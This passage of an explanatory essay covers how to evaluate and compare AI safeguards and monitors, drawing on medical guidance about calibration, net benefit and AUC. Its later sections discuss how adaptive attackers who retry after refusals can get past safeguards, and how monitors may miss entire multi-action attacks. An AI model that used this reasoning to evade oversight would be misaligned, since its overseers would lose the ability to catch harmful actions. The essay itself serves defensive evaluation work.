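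A proper score is the right kind of measure for such a forecast, but the Brier score barely penalizes errors in probabilities this small. Suppose the true risk is 0.5%, so that the release has an expected loss of 5 units for a gain of 1, and a forecaster states 0.05%. Her error raises her expected Brier score by only 0.00002, or 0.4% of a perfect forecaster's expected score. It raises her expected log score by 0.007, or about 22% of a perfect forecaster's. The log score is therefore better for judging her record, though few forecasters will have enough outcomes at such low probabilities for the difference to show.

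The developer should account for this uncertainty when she decides. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 0.05% and a 20% chance that it is 0.5%, she should compare the average, 0.14%, with her limit of 0.1%. The average is above the limit, so she shouldn't release the model, even though the forecast is probably correct.

### What the medical guidance recommends

Medical researchers have had longer to work out how to evaluate risk scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) review 32 measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, guidance published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They check whether the correct probabilities give the best expected result on each measure, and whether the measure either ignores the consequences of errors or accounts for them properly. Seventeen measures pass both tests, and only the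 F1 score fails both. They recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores for each outcome.

The preprint *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) shows why these metrics belong together, using a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women awaiting surgery, the model's AUC was 0.91, but the calibration plot showed that its probabilities were too low, with 23% more cancers than predicted. At the usual threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 benign tumours. This gave a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for performing the more extensive surgery on everyone. Because nearly half of the women had cancer and the threshold was low, an AUC of 0.91 corresponded here to a gain equivalent to catching about 14 more cancers per 1,000 patients.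 Van Calster and colleagues therefore say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

Recalibrating the model improved every strictly proper score but made accuracy and F1 considerably worse. The correction raised the predicted probabilities, which put more women above the threshold. The model therefore found more cancers but also raised more false alarms, which is worthwhile when a missed cancer is nine times as bad as unnecessary surgery. Similarly, a developer who judged a guard model by its F1 score could reject a useful correction.

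The guidance also conflicts with the earlier advice to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Van Calster and colleagues argue that fixed minimums for either rate have no basis in decision theory, because the right balance depends on costs and the base rate. The objection is fair when costs determine the threshold, but the metric is sensible when the limit is reviewers' time. When harm is very rare, a false-positive rate of 1% means flagging about 1% of traffic, so the true-positive rate at that point is roughly the share of harmful cases that a review queue of that size would contain.

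Medical researchers don't consistently follow this advice themselves. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine-learning models for cardiac surgery, found that few studies plot net benefit across thresholds.

### Where the medical assumptions may fail

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients can often expect next year's patients to be similar, and Millard and colleagues assume that the base rate stays the same. An AI developer has less reason to expect a stable base rate. A new model may misbehave ten times as often as the last one, or a tenth as often, and a jailbreak that spreads online can multiply harmful requests within a day.

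The score for uncertain base rates allows for such changes, but it assumes that harmful cases continue to look the same. This is plausible for tumours, which look the same whatever threshold a hospital uses, but attackers change their prompts when a safeguard blocks them. If a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. A true-positive rate measured on a fixed set of old attacks can therefore be far too high, and correcting for the base rate would not fix it.

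Net benefit also treats each miss as separate damage. But an attack may involve many actions, and catching one may be enough to stop it. Suppose each attack takes 50 harmful actions and a monitor catches 10% of all harmful actions. If its misses are independent, it catches at least one action in 99.5% of attacks. If it catches every action in some attacks and none in the others, it stops 10% of attacks. The net benefit per action is the same in both cases, so the evaluator should count whole attacks.

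Finally, the women in the ovarian study all had surgery, so doctors could find out which tumours were malignant. In AI oversight, nobody reads most of the transcripts that a monitor doesn't flag, so the number of misses in a net benefit calculation is an estimate, and often a poor one.

### What a comparison of two safeguards should report

A report comparing two safeguards should contain:

- A description of the decision, including what happens after a flag and either the plausible costs of each error or the size of the review queue. Without this, readers can't tell which metric applies.
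- Results for both safeguards on the same cases, with the number of harmful and harmless ones and how the evaluator found them. Van Calster and colleagues warn against comparing results from different datasets, and cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer kind. Detecting a difference in calibration often takes more.
- The number of misses and false alarms at the thresholds the safeguards will use, and how the developer set those thresholds. These counts let a reader with different costs work out her own result.
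- Net benefit over the plausible thresholds and base rates, next to flagging everything and flagging nothing. For a queue, the report should instead give the number of harmful cases found at each realistic queue size.
- AUC and the ROC curve, with a logarithmic scale for low false-positive rates. They show how good each safeguard could become with a better threshold or recalibration, and whether the curves cross.
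- Calibration plots before and after the same recalibration, tested on cases that weren't used to fit it. A plot shows whether the scores are too high or too low, which ECE doesn't.
- The distribution of scores for harmful and harmless cases. This would reveal a cluster of attacks just below the threshold, or a safeguard that gives almost every case the same score.
- Separate results for each language, type of harm and type of attack. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a hospital risk score had a better AUC for African American patients than for white patients but was badly miscalibrated for them, though the sample was too small to generalize.
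- Results against attackers who can see refusals and try again, counted per attack. The other items describe how the safeguards handle a fixed set of cases, and the better one on that set may be easier to get around.
- Uncertainty intervals for the differences between the safeguards, and the score and label for every case where publishing them is safe. Other people could then calculate any metric the report left out.
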